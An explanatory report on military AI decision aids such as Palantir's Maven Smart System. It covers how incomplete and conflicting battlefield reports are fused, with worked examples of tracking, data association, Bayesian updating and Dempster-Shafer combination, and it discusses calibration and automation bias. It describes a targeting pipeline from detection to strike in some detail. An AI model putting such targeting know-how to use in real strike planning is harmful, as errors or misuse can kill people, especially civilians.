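# Military AI decision aids and incomplete battlefield information

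## Battlefield decision aids and the gaps in what they know

A military decision aid, often called an AI decision-support system, is software that analyses data and gives a military user an assessment or recommendation, which the user may accept or reject. For example, it might label an object in a satellite image "rocket launcher" (an assessment) or rank the aircraft that could attack it (a recommendation). The operator is anyone who acts on this output, from an analyst to a commander.

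A decision aid only gives advice, whereas an autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without any further human decision. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of military decision aids, makes a similar distinction. It excludes software that physically controls a weapon, such as the final guidance of a missile, and covers only cases in which a human uses an AI system to make a decision. In practice, advice and action can be closely linked. With the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting, an operator can pick a target that the software has found, choose a weapon and order the strike without leaving the screen. The operator makes the decision, but may know little about the target beyond what the screen shows.

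Vendors and armed forces propose using decision aids for tasks ranging from mapping friendly and enemy units to planning supply routes and forecasting how a battle will end. Probasco and colleagues are most sceptical of the forecasts, because human decisions do not follow well-understood physical laws and nobody can observe them fully. But even the more modest task of locating units depends on incomplete data.

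### The Maven Smart System

The platform came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and the data-integration company Palantir stepped in. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives this history and distinguishes the programme from the platform. "Maven" is the whole programme, which includes image-recognition models, and the Smart System is the platform that takes in those models' output along with much else. Test results for a recognition model's accuracy therefore don't measure the accuracy of the platform.

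In 2024 the installation at Central Command, the US headquarters responsible for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited by CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. The feeds include drone video, satellite images, radar, and intercepted signals and documents. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) also lists troop records and the state of supplies. Fusion means combining reports from several sources into one estimate of what is where. The result is called the fused picture, which is the map or list of objects that operators see.

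Armed forces call a display of this kind a common operational picture when more than one headquarters shares an identical version. Staff officers used to make one by hand, with symbols on a map; now command software assembles it. Units that see the same map can coordinate, but a wrong symbol reaches all of them at once. If three headquarters agree that a launcher is at a crossroads, their agreement is no evidence that it is there, because all three read it off the same map.

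Maven also contains tools built on large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe one tool for analysing uploaded files, another that provides interactive assistants, and a third for building new functions without code. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can also search thousands of image detections for patterns over time. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that US officials put the volume of text at about six million pages a day.

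The models behind these tools changed during 2026. They had run on Anthropic's Claude until the company fell out with the Pentagon over limits on its use. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* lists the successors he named, which include models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and openly published ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar was describing his own company's product, but if he is right, what operators learned about Claude's typical errors may not apply to the models they use now.

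The platform has spread quickly. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that a May 2024 contract would bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. CSIS gives a figure of more than 20,000 users for May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. By these figures, the number of users doubled in roughly six months during 2025 and in somewhat under eight months during 2026, not far from Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months. These official counts don't measure the platform's reliability.

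Since 1 October 2026, every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has been able to get Maven accounts on any network its people are allowed to use. Before then, Terrill writes, the licence covered only specific units and a single network for secret material. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit. In a March 2026 memo, the Pentagon ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, meaning a permanent line in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September.

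Outside the United States, NATO acquired Maven in March 2025, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland signed for it at the end of November 2026. The five-year contract is worth about $300 million and covers every branch of the Polish forces. Maven's Polish codename is Saturn, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir* reports that the system is meant to help build a common operational picture and offer commanders possible courses of action. Six other European defence authorities use Palantir software, though not all use Maven, and the Dutch army wants a European replacement by 2028.

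Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

### One vehicle, from sensor to screen

Suppose a truck with a covered load passes under a drone at 9:10 a.m. The truck and its figures are hypothetical, but the steps follow how fusion software generally works, with details of Maven where CSIS provides them.

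The first step is detection, in which an image-recognition model scans video frame by frame and marks regions that resemble objects in its training images. On a Maven screen, a yellow box appears around a truck. The model gives each marked region a label and a confidence score, such as "vehicle, 0.91".

The software then tries to match the new detection with earlier reports. At four minutes past nine, a ground radar logged a moving object four kilometres to the south. A vehicle doing 40 kilometres an hour covers that distance in six minutes, so the two reports fit and the software joins them into a track. A track is a system's record of one object over time, based on the assumption that successive reports come from the same object. That assumption can be wrong without any visible sign. If the radar logged a second truck that then turned off behind a hill, the track now combines reports of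 two different vehicles.

The software next classifies the vehicle. The image model might assign a probability of 0.55 to "rocket launcher" and 0.40 to "cargo truck". If a radio transmission is then intercepted nearby, on a frequency that a rocket unit has used before, the software might raise the probability of "rocket launcher" to 0.80. Whether 0.80 is right depends on how often ordinary radio traffic uses that frequency and whether the transmission came from this vehicle.

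The result then has to be shown on a map, where a red symbol labeled "launcher" takes up very little room. The six minutes without observation, the possible second truck and the 0.40 for "cargo truck" would take up much more, so a designer has to decide how much of this the operator sees at first glance and how much only after a click.

When the operator selects the symbol, the software recommends ways to strike the target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, the user compares aircraft and other weapons near the target by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm can rank them. These criteria all concern the weapons, so the ranking adds no evidence that the truck is a launcher, although seeing it may make the operator feel closer to settling the whole question.

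In the last step, the operator can confirm the label, reject it, ask for another look, or order the strike and watch the effects through the same feeds. CSIS says that human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels and that the platform speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". CSIS offers evidence on speed and staffing but gives no error rates, either with or without the software.

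### How battlefield information comes apart

Fragmented information is information that is missing, late, contradictory or split between systems that do not exchange it. It has several causes, which need different remedies.

- No sensor is looking. A satellite photographs a valley at ten in the morning and does not return until the next day. A column that drives in at noon leaves no mark on the map. An empty stretch of map may look the same whether a sensor searched it and found nothing or no sensor searched it.
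- The record is old. A target database is the official record of sites and their functions from which planners draw strike targets. An entry lists a building as a barracks, but the soldiers left two years ago and a clinic moved in, and nobody changed the entry.
- Two sources disagree. Drone video suggests that the truck is a launcher, while an informant reports that it delivers cement. Software that averages the two arrives at a middling number, and an operator who sees only that number cannot tell a conflict between good sources from a single vague one.
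- The enemy deceives. A crew parks an inflatable launcher in a field and puts a heater inside, so that the ordinary camera and the infrared camera agree. Probasco and colleagues point out that adversaries differ in their skill at deception and at avoiding surveillance, so a thin file on an enemy unit may reflect the unit's competence more than its absence.
- Databases are not linked. An aid agency gives its convoy route to a liaison office, which types it into a system that the targeting staff's map does not read. CSIS describes the years before Maven in these terms: sensors with incompatible data formats, and analysts who worked from printouts from terminals in different places.
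- A communications link breaks. Jamming cuts off an infantry company's radio, and the company then moves three kilometres. The map keeps its symbol at the old position. Poor communications are one reason why, as Probasco and colleagues observe, commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own forces.

Too much data can also cause problems. Probasco and colleagues describe platforms that flood the data stream with readings from one sensor in one area, which leads people and computers to give that source too much weight. In the worst case, they double count, treating two reports from the same source as independent confirmation of each other.

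Platforms like Maven most directly address the problem of unlinked databases. Vincent describes Maven as the centre of a plan to consolidate "sprawling and fragmented" command systems into one operating picture. That work is unfinished. CSIS cites an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, that found restrictive data rules and duplicated effort in the wider programme. Stanley said in September 2026, while talking about supply chains, that the department was not good at understanding its "entire data architecture". Linking every database would not put a camera over the valley or expose the heated decoy. It could also make gaps harder to notice, because an operator has less reason to suspect that something is missing from a map that visibly draws on 179 sources than from three printouts.

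Even with these gaps, a commander need not wait for complete information. Probasco and colleagues cite the American general Colin Powell's rule that a commander should act with between 40 and 70 per cent of the information, because waiting for more often means deciding too late. To follow such a rule, a commander needs some idea of how much information is missing.

### Confidence, calibration and reliance

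Software usually indicates uncertainty with a confidence score, a number attached to an output to show how likely it is to be right, such as the 0.80 on the launcher. The scores are well calibrated if they match the software's actual accuracy. Calibration is perfect if P(correct | score = s) = s for every score s. For example, of 1,000 objects labeled with a score of 0.80, 800 should be labeled correctly. If only 600 are, the software is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that score.

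Good calibration does not by itself make a program useful. If three in ten vehicles on a road belong to the enemy, a program that gives every vehicle a 0.30 chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. A program that is well calibrated in one setting may also be poorly calibrated in another. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston and would not necessarily do well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. Its confidence scores could become unreliable as well as its labels. Checking calibration requires finding out afterwards what the objects really were. In a war, that is hard when a vehicle has driven away, and often harder when a missile has destroyed it.

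Misplaced confidence means relying on an output more than its evidence warrants. It can arise in the calculation, on the display or in the user.

Double counting makes the calculated number too high, and so does a score that measures how closely a picture resembles a launcher but leaves out the chance that the crew built a decoy.

A display can omit or distort a sound number. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of wording the same figure. The first is that there is a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. The second is that unrest followed within a stated number of weeks in 90 per cent of the cases where certain indicators were present. The second wording lets a reader ask how many cases there were and whether this one resembles them. Language models can also produce falsehoods in the same assured tone as facts, along with reasons that had no part in producing the answer. Readers can also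 mistake estimates for observations. According to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, a second-hand account of an interview with a command official, staff at US Transportation Command built tools inside Maven that filled gaps in fuel and maintenance data. Filling gaps is reasonable practice in logistics, but it becomes risky if the screen does not show which values somebody measured and which the software supplied.

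In the user, the cause is automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice. Researchers look for it in two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by confirming "launcher" when the video plainly shows a milk tanker. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the software did not flag it, such as a real launcher that crosses the frame without a yellow box. Probasco and colleagues expect automation bias to be especially troublesome in tasks that involve large amounts of data, because people assume computers are better at them. Bloomberg attributes the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 to over-reliance on Maven's AI by Central Command staff, which Sankar disputes, according to Clubic.

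Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting automated advice that is right or more reliable than the alternative. Distrusting the software is therefore not always safer. If the software is more accurate than the operator, an operator who overrides every label may kill more people by mistake than one who follows it. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that an operator trusted the software too much. Someone who acts on well-calibrated confidence scores of 0.95 will be wrong about one time in twenty, even though relying on them was justified.

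The location of the fault matters because fixing one problem can leave others in place. Recalibrating confidence scores does little for an operator whose map never shows them, and training operators to rely on the scores makes things worse if the scores are inflated.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to work out what follows from stated assumptions, for example that a combined estimate will be too certain if the software treats copies of one report as separate reports. To learn how often fielded systems make that mistake, they need to test the software on data whose true answers they know. Such tests can measure accuracy and calibration directly, but the results hold for data like the test data, and the tests seldom include an enemy trying to fool the system.

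Experiments with people provide the best evidence about the user. Experimenters can randomly choose which participants receive wrong advice, which lets them separate the effect of that advice from other causes of error. But laboratory experiments are less realistic than combat because no lives are at stake, and a volunteer with a mouse may behave differently from a trained crew in its third week of fighting.

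Accident inquiries can study the real crews and often the system's own logs. They can show how a particular chain of errors unfolded but not how often such errors occur, because nobody investigates the many days when operators relied on the same software and it was right. Records from current wars are the most directly relevant to systems like Maven and the hardest to check. Much of the detail is secret, and much of what becomes public comes from officials and contractors with a programme to defend, or from anonymous insiders with a complaint. Armed forces rarely publish how often operators accepted the software's advice and what share of that advice was wrong, though these figures would settle most arguments.

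## How incomplete and conflicting reports are combined

Fusion software must work out which reports concern the same object and what those reports jointly imply about it. Engineers usually divide this problem using the JDL model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research body. A subgroup of that body drew up the model in the late 1980s, with one level each for objects, situations, threats and the fusion process itself. A revision in the late 1990s added a level for raw signals and widened "threats" to "impacts". Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), several of whom helped to develop the model, trace the model's history in *Evolution of the JDL Model*, an article in the magazine of the International Society of Information Fusion (ISIF). The table applies the revised levels to the hypothetical truck with the covered load.

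| Level | What the software estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patterns in raw signals | A warm, box-shaped patch in a video frame |
| 1 | One object's position, movement and type | A rocket launcher heading north at 40 km/h |
| 2 | Relations among objects | The launcher and two nearby trucks form a rocket battery |
| 3 | Courses of action and their outcomes | The battery could fire on an airfield within the hour |
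| 4 | The condition of the fusion system | The camera points half a degree too far left |

Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* lists scene understanding and force structure analysis as typical Level 2 work. Conclusions at this level and above depend on more things being right than those at lower levels. Suppose the software infers a rocket battery from three vehicles, each labelled with a well-calibrated confidence score of 0.80. If errors in the labels are independent, all three labels are right in only 51 per cent of such cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The software must also be right that the vehicles belong together.

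Information can also flow down the levels. A known battery nearby makes it more likely that a vehicle of uncertain type is a launcher. Steinberg and colleagues therefore warn against treating the level numbers as a fixed order of processing. They add that machine learning may infer a situation directly from measurements, skipping the level at which older software would have identified each object.

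Steinberg and colleagues claim no special authority for the fusion model ("We made it up") and describe continuing disputes about what it should cover. Level 4 originally included controlling the system, for example by redirecting a sensor, but the revised version covers only estimating the system's condition. Other researchers have proposed a Level 5 for the user's part in fusion. The 1987 definition of fusion included evaluating the need for additional sources. Steinberg and colleagues now prefer a shorter definition, "the process of combining data to estimate entity states", and assign the choice of what to collect next to a parallel set of management functions. A system built with only the estimating functions would not check whether it needs more data.

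### Bayes' rule and three reports about one vehicle

Bayes' rule prescribes how to revise a probability when a new report arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a statement is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report | launcher) / P(report | other vehicle)

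The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often the report occurs with launchers than with other vehicles.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the vehicles in an area are launchers. Source A reports a launcher for 90 per cent of launchers and 20 per cent of other vehicles. Source B, which is independent of A, reports one for 80 per cent of launchers and 20 per cent of other vehicles. Source C reports nothing, as it does for 30 per cent of launchers and 90 per cent of other vehicles.

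| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A reports a launcher | 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| B reports a launcher | 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| C reports nothing | 0.30 / 0.90 = 1/3 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

Counting vehicles gives the same answer. Among 10,000 vehicles there are 1,000 launchers and 9,000 others. A reports 900 of the launchers but also 1,800 of the others, so its report raises the probability of a launcher to only a third, even though A detects nine launchers in ten. B reports 720 of those 900 launchers and 360 of those 1,800 other vehicles. C does not report 216 of those 720 launchers and 324 of those 360 other vehicles. A and B but not C therefore report 540 vehicles, of which 216, or 40 per cent, are launchers.

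A's report is the strongest of the three, even though the last column shows it adding 23 percentage points and B's adding 33. These amounts depend on the order in which the reports arrive. If B's report had come first, it would have raised the probability from 10 to 31 per cent, and A's would then have raised it from 31 to 67. The likelihood ratios are the same in any order, so they are the better measure of what each source contributed.

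The lack of a report from C divides the odds by three only because C had a clear view. If cloud had blocked that view, C would have reported nothing whether the vehicle was a launcher or not, so the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and the probability would have stayed at 67 per cent. If the map is blank in both cases, its users cannot tell whether the probability is 67 or 40 per cent.

The result is also sensitive to the starting figure. Together the three reports multiply the odds that the vehicle is a launcher by six, which gives a probability of 72 per cent where 30 per cent of vehicles are launchers and 11 per cent where only 2 per cent are. The result is equally sensitive to the error rates. If enemy decoys raised A's rate of false reports from 20 to 60 per cent, the 40 per cent in the table should be 18 per cent.

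Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if A and B make mistakes independently. If B merely passed on A's report, B's ratio should be 1, and using 4 would count A's report twice.

### Deciding which report belongs to which track

All of this assumes that the three reports concern the same vehicle. If A's report was about a truck 200 metres behind, the correct calculation leaves out the factor of 4.5, and the probability that the vehicle in front is a launcher is 13 per cent instead of 40. A system that wrongly includes the factor carries the error into every later update.

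Engineers call matching reports to tracks "data association". *State Estimation* (2026) notes that it is trivial with a single object and very few false reports, and perhaps most complicated when a system tracks many objects at once, a problem that first arose with radar.

The software begins by predicting where each object should be now. It often does this with a Kalman filter, a method that projects the object's last position and speed forward and then corrects the projection with a new report. Next it draws a gate around the prediction and ignores reports outside it. Li and Bar-Shalom (1996), in *Tracking in Clutter With Nearest Neighbor Filters*, define the usual gate as every position z for which

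(z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ) ≤ γ

where ẑ is the predicted position of the report, S describes the expected size and direction of the error, and γ sets how wide the gate is. The left side is a squared distance in standard deviations. With an expected error of 100 metres in every direction and γ = 16, the gate is a circle with a radius of 400 metres. If the error model is right, such a gate shuts out a true report only about once in 3,000 times. It does nothing to shut out a second truck 150 metres away.

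The simplest way to choose among the reports inside the gate is to take the nearest. With several tracks, global nearest neighbour software scores every pairing of track and report and picks the set of pairs with the lowest total distance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this method as fast and effective in fairly unambiguous scenes, but notes that it keeps only one answer even when several are plausible.

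Li and Bar-Shalom calculated how treating the nearest report as the right one affects a filter's accuracy. A nearest-neighbour filter calculates its own expected error, which shrinks by the same amount whether the report came from the tracked vehicle or from something else. When the report is false, the actual error grows on average. In a case they describe as typical, the sensor detects the vehicle 70 per cent of the time and an average of almost three false reports fall inside the gate. Their formulas then give a 54 per cent chance that the nearest report is false and a 44 per cent chance that it is the right one. In the remaining cases the gate is empty. The update therefore makes the position estimate worse on average, but the calculated error still falls by 98 per cent of the amount that would be justified if the report were known to come from the vehicle.

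The error grows because each prediction starts from the last estimate. A false report shifts the estimate and the next gate moves with it, so reports from the true vehicle begin to fall near the gate's edge and then outside it. Li and Bar-Shalom found that the calculated and actual errors usually differ greatly, especially while the filter is losing its target. An operator who sees the calculated error as a small circle on the map gets the least warning during that period.

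Joint probabilistic data association accounts for uncertainty about which report belongs to a track. It updates the track with an average of all the reports in the gate, each weighted by the probability that it is the right match. Another weight covers the chance that the sensor missed the vehicle. Suppose one report lies 200 metres north of the prediction, with a 60 per cent chance of being the right match, and another lies 200 metres south, with a 40 per cent chance. The average is 40 metres north, where there is no vehicle. The method can reflect this uncertainty by raising the expected error to about 200 metres, but a map symbol without an error range shows only the average.

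Averaging can also pull neighbouring tracks together until they merge. Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom, in the same ISIF issue as Steinberg and colleagues, describe how the developers of ARTAS, a European air traffic system, adopted a version of the method that avoids this. ARTAS now fuses radar and other reports for air traffic control in 43 Eurocontrol member countries and several others. Its record shows that these methods can work at scale, though airliner crews don't try to avoid detection as rocket launcher crews do.

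### Keeping several explanations open

Multiple-hypothesis tracking, which Donald Reid presented in 1978, postpones deciding which reports belong to which object. *Forty Years of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (Chong, Mori and Reid, 2019) explains that the method came out of research on tracking ships at sea. Contacts were sparse and positions alone were often not enough to tell ships apart, so it made sense to wait for a more distinctive observation. In the meantime, the software keeps several hypotheses, each a complete account of where all the reports came from, and updates them when new reports arrive.

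1. It extends every hypothesis in every allowed way. A report may continue an existing track, reveal a new object or be a false alarm.
2. It multiplies the probability of each old hypothesis by the likelihood of the extension. A track that gets no report also earns a factor. If the sensor detects such vehicles 70 per cent of the time, the factor is 0.30, which is how source C's silence entered the launcher calculation.
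3. It deletes improbable hypotheses, merges those with similar tracks and splits the problem into groups that it can solve separately.

The deletions are unavoidable because the number of hypotheses grows so quickly. Starting from one track, with one new report per scan, there are 3 hypotheses after the first scan, 10 after the second, 37 after the third and 151 after the fourth.

Suppose a launcher and a cargo truck drive into a wood and one vehicle comes out on the far side. Nearest-neighbour software immediately assigns that vehicle to whichever track fits better, even if only by a few metres. Multiple-hypothesis software keeps both possibilities. If a clear photograph ten minutes later shows a flat cargo bed, the software drops the possibility that the launcher came out and places the launcher's track back in the wood.

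This works only while the true hypothesis is still on the list, because a later photograph cannot restore one that the software has deleted. A track's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. Chong and colleagues write that this figure is almost always approximate because the software can rarely list every hypothesis.

Much of the remaining information about uncertainty is lost when one platform sends its results to another. Sending several hypotheses takes more bandwidth than sending the raw measurements, so almost all practical systems that share tracks send a single hypothesis made up of high-quality tracks. The headquarters that receives it cannot tell whether another hypothesis was almost as likely. Delays or lost messages can also lead platforms to choose different hypotheses, which leaves them with conflicting pictures. Platforms can even fail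 to agree on how to label a track, as happened with the track numbers aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988.

When a rival hypothesis becomes more likely than the leading one, a symbol on the operator's map can jump or change identity. Chong and colleagues say that this display problem has received less attention than the algorithms. Smoothing out the jumps would make the map easier to read, but it would also remove one of the few visible signs that the software's estimate is uncertain.

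Tracks can also end too soon. *Attention-Bayesian Hybrid Approach to Modular Multiple Particle Tracking* (2025) compares its method with software that removes a hypothesis after a set number of scans without a match. On a battlefield, a rule like that would remove a truck parked under trees from the map even though it had not moved.

### Dempster-Shafer theory and belief in "unknown"

Bayes' rule requires all the probability to be divided among the possibilities, even when a source can't distinguish between them. If a camera supports "launcher" with 60 per cent, the other 40 per cent has to go to the other possibilities, even if the camera provides no evidence for them. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s from earlier work by Arthur Dempster, allows the 40 per cent to remain uncommitted to any particular possibility.

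Each source distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities. Mass on {launcher} supports that answer alone. Mass on {launcher, cargo truck} means that it is one of the two and the source can't say which. If those are the only possibilities, this is the mass for "unknown". To combine two sources, *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules* gives Dempster's rule in a form equivalent to this:

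m(X) = [sum of m₁(Y) × m₂(Z) over all pairs whose overlap is X] / (1 − k)

Here k, the conflict, is the sum of the products for pairs with no overlap. Dividing by 1 − k brings the total back to 1.

Say the camera gives 0.6 to "launcher" and 0.4 to "unknown", while an informant gives 0.3 to "cargo truck" and 0.7 to "unknown". The products are:

- launcher: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- cargo truck: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12
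- unknown: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- conflict: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

Dividing the first three by 0.82 gives 0.51 for "launcher", 0.15 for "cargo truck" and 0.34 for "unknown". The theory therefore gives a range for "launcher", from 0.51, which the evidence directly supports, to 0.85, which it does not contradict. An operator can see from a wide range that the evidence is thin, but not from a single figure of 60 per cent.

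Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, gave a famous counterexample to Dempster's rule. He used medical diagnoses, but the same problem arises with vehicles. Suppose a camera assigns 0.99 to "launcher" and 0.01 to "ambulance", while a radio sensor assigns 0.99 to "fuel tanker" and 0.01 to "ambulance". They overlap only on "ambulance", with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rest is conflict, so k = 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − k gives "ambulance" a combined value of 1, or certainty, although each sensor assigned it only 0.01.

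The rule still makes the ambulance certain if 0.99 and 0.01 are replaced with 0.9 and 0.1. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) cites a generalised version of this example by Smarandache and Dezert, critics of the rule, in which the result does not depend on the numbers the two sources supply.

Defenders reply that the rule's result follows from its inputs. The camera's report gave "fuel tanker" no mass, which ruled it out, and the radio sensor's report ruled out "launcher" in the same way. If both reports are fully reliable and the list of possibilities is complete, only the ambulance remains. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the sources' figures are probabilities and the three vehicles start out equally likely.

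On this view the mistake lies in the zeros. It can be corrected by giving each source a 1 per cent chance of being unreliable and moving that 1 per cent of its mass to "unknown". Dempster's rule then gives 49 per cent each to "launcher" and "fuel tanker", about 1.5 per cent to "ambulance" and 0.5 per cent to "unknown", which is a sensible summary of two good sources that contradict each other.

Another defence of Dempster's rule is that nobody should use its result without first checking k, the degree of conflict between the sources. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* calls this trivially true, but objects that no theory fixes in advance how much conflict is too much, so engineers choose a threshold more or less arbitrarily. Haenni also defended the rule by arguing that Zadeh's example is misleading. *DSmT*, a paper that sets out a rival theory, answers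 that he solved a modified version of the example. In practice, when k is very close to 1, the rule divides by a number near zero, and rounding errors can make the output unstable.

Other rules assign the conflicting belief elsewhere. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several of them on the 0.9 and 0.1 version. The table shows the same rules applied to the camera and the radio sensor.

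| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Division removes it | Ambulance 1 |
| Smets | It stays as a separate figure | Ambulance 0.0001, conflict 0.9999 |
| Yager | It goes to "unknown" | Ambulance 0.0001, unknown 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | It goes to "one of the two that conflict" | Launcher or tanker 0.98, the rest divided among the other combinations |
| Proportional redistribution | It returns to the conflicting answers in proportion to their mass | Launcher and tanker almost 0.5 each, ambulance 0.0003 |

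Smets's version allows for the right answer not being on the list, for instance because nobody thought to include that type of vehicle. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares proportional redistribution to taking an average. An average is reasonable here, but in general, two weak sources that agree strengthen each other less under averaging than under Bayes' rule.

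The rules also respond differently to later evidence. *An Introduction to the DSm Theory* objects that after a severe conflict, neither Dempster's rule nor Smets's version responds to new sources. Under Dempster's rule, if "ambulance" has a mass of 1, it keeps that mass however strongly a third source supports "launcher". If the third source rules out "ambulance" entirely, the rule gives no result. Under Smets's version, any mass assigned to conflict stays there when new sources are added.

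Much of this criticism comes from people who advocate one of the alternatives, so their ranking of the rules calls for some caution. Their arithmetic is correct, and the rule's defenders don't dispute it. The two sides disagree about whether real sensors ever justify giving a possibility a value of zero, which they rarely do. For a decision aid, how the software handles k, the measure of conflict between reports, may matter more than the choice of rule. An operator who sees only "ambulance, 1.00" can't tell that the reports conflicted. Also displaying the conflict of 0.9999 would give the operator a reason to ask for another look.

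A battlefield report can be imperfect, correlated with other reports and inconsistent with them all at once, and no single rule for combining data works for every defect. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a Naval Postgraduate School study of a decision aid for air defence, lists separate groups of fusion methods for imperfect, correlated and inconsistent data.

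### Learned fusion

The methods described so far require an engineer to specify how often each source errs, how vehicles move and which sources are independent. A neural network learns a substitute for these specifications from examples. *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Sensor Data Fusion* (Mihaylova and Koch, 2023) describes a trend towards such data-driven methods. It lists image-processing networks and transformers, the design behind language models, among the tools researchers now use for fusion.

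A network might classify vehicles from video, radar and radio signals. A separate part of the network turns each input into a list of numbers, and later layers combine the lists. In a transformer, these layers calculate how much each piece of input should affect the interpretation of the others. The final layer gives a score for each vehicle type, and the scores add up to 1. During training, the software compares the scores with the correct labels for many thousands of examples and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.

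The network's main advantage is that it can find patterns nobody specified. It may learn that a certain outline means little by itself but a lot when combined with a certain heat pattern. It can also learn that video and infrared tend to fail together in dust, and so give their agreement less weight than Bayes' rule would if an engineer had wrongly assumed the two were independent. But it can learn this only if the training data includes dusty scenes.

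In the worked launcher example, the 10 per cent starting figure is stated, so anyone can challenge it. A network's starting figure is harder to see because it comes from the mix of vehicles in the training set. Suppose half of the training vehicles were launchers, a common choice when engineers want enough examples of each type. Even if the network had learned exactly how much weight to give every report, it would start from even odds, multiply them by six and give a score of 86 per cent instead of the correct 40. An engineer who knows the mix of vehicles in both the training set and the field can correct the score, but an operator who sees only the 86 per cent cannot.

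The error rates of A, B and C disappear in the same way, so nobody can just change A's 20 per cent to 60 when decoys turn up. If the network receives the same row of zeros when the radio sensor is off as when it is on but detects nothing, it cannot distinguish the two cases that gave 67 and 40 per cent. Engineers can add a signal that marks a sensor as absent and train the network with some inputs removed, but they have to choose to do this. Scores that must add up to 1 also leave no room for "unknown" or for k.

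Mihaylova and Koch describe some of these difficulties as unsolved as of 2023. They write that AI methods need to cope with missing and incomplete data, that it is still hard to represent confidence and uncertainty across very different kinds of data, and that deep learning for tracking many objects with several types of sensor is still an open area of research. Networks have improved since then, but they still need a source for their starting figures and error rates.

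Data association also remains a problem. If the software pairs a video image of one truck with a radio signal from another before the network receives them, the network classifies a vehicle that does not exist. Some designs therefore let the network do the matching and use an explicit model for the motion. *Attention-Bayesian Hybrid Approach to Modular Multiple Particle Tracking*, an example from outside the battlefield, changes only how the software matches reports to tracks. It keeps the Kalman filter, so the predicted position and its expected error can still be inspected. Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom also favour combining the two approaches for self-driving cars, because methods that rely only on patterns in past data may not capture every driving situation. This concern is greater with an enemy who deliberately changes tactics.

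Language models extend fusion to text, which older methods could hardly use. A typical system searches a collection of documents, gives the model the relevant passages along with the operator's question, and has it write an answer. The model can connect "the covered truck by the mill" in a patrol report with "vehicle 3, grid 4471" in a log, a form of data association that gating, which matches reports by position, could not perform. It can also process an informant's hints and qualifications, which an engineer would find hard to express as likelihood ratios.

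As the model writes, it calculates probabilities only for the next word. Suppose the search finds a patrol report of a truck with launch rails, a message about a cement delivery and a day-old report of a launcher at the mill. The model may write that "a launcher is probably near the mill", but it hasn't multiplied odds to arrive at "probably". The sentence doesn't show what share of the area's vehicles are launchers, how often this patrol makes mistakes, or whether the old and new reports trace back to the same witness. It also leaves out any document that the search failed to find, with no blank field to show the reader that something is missing.

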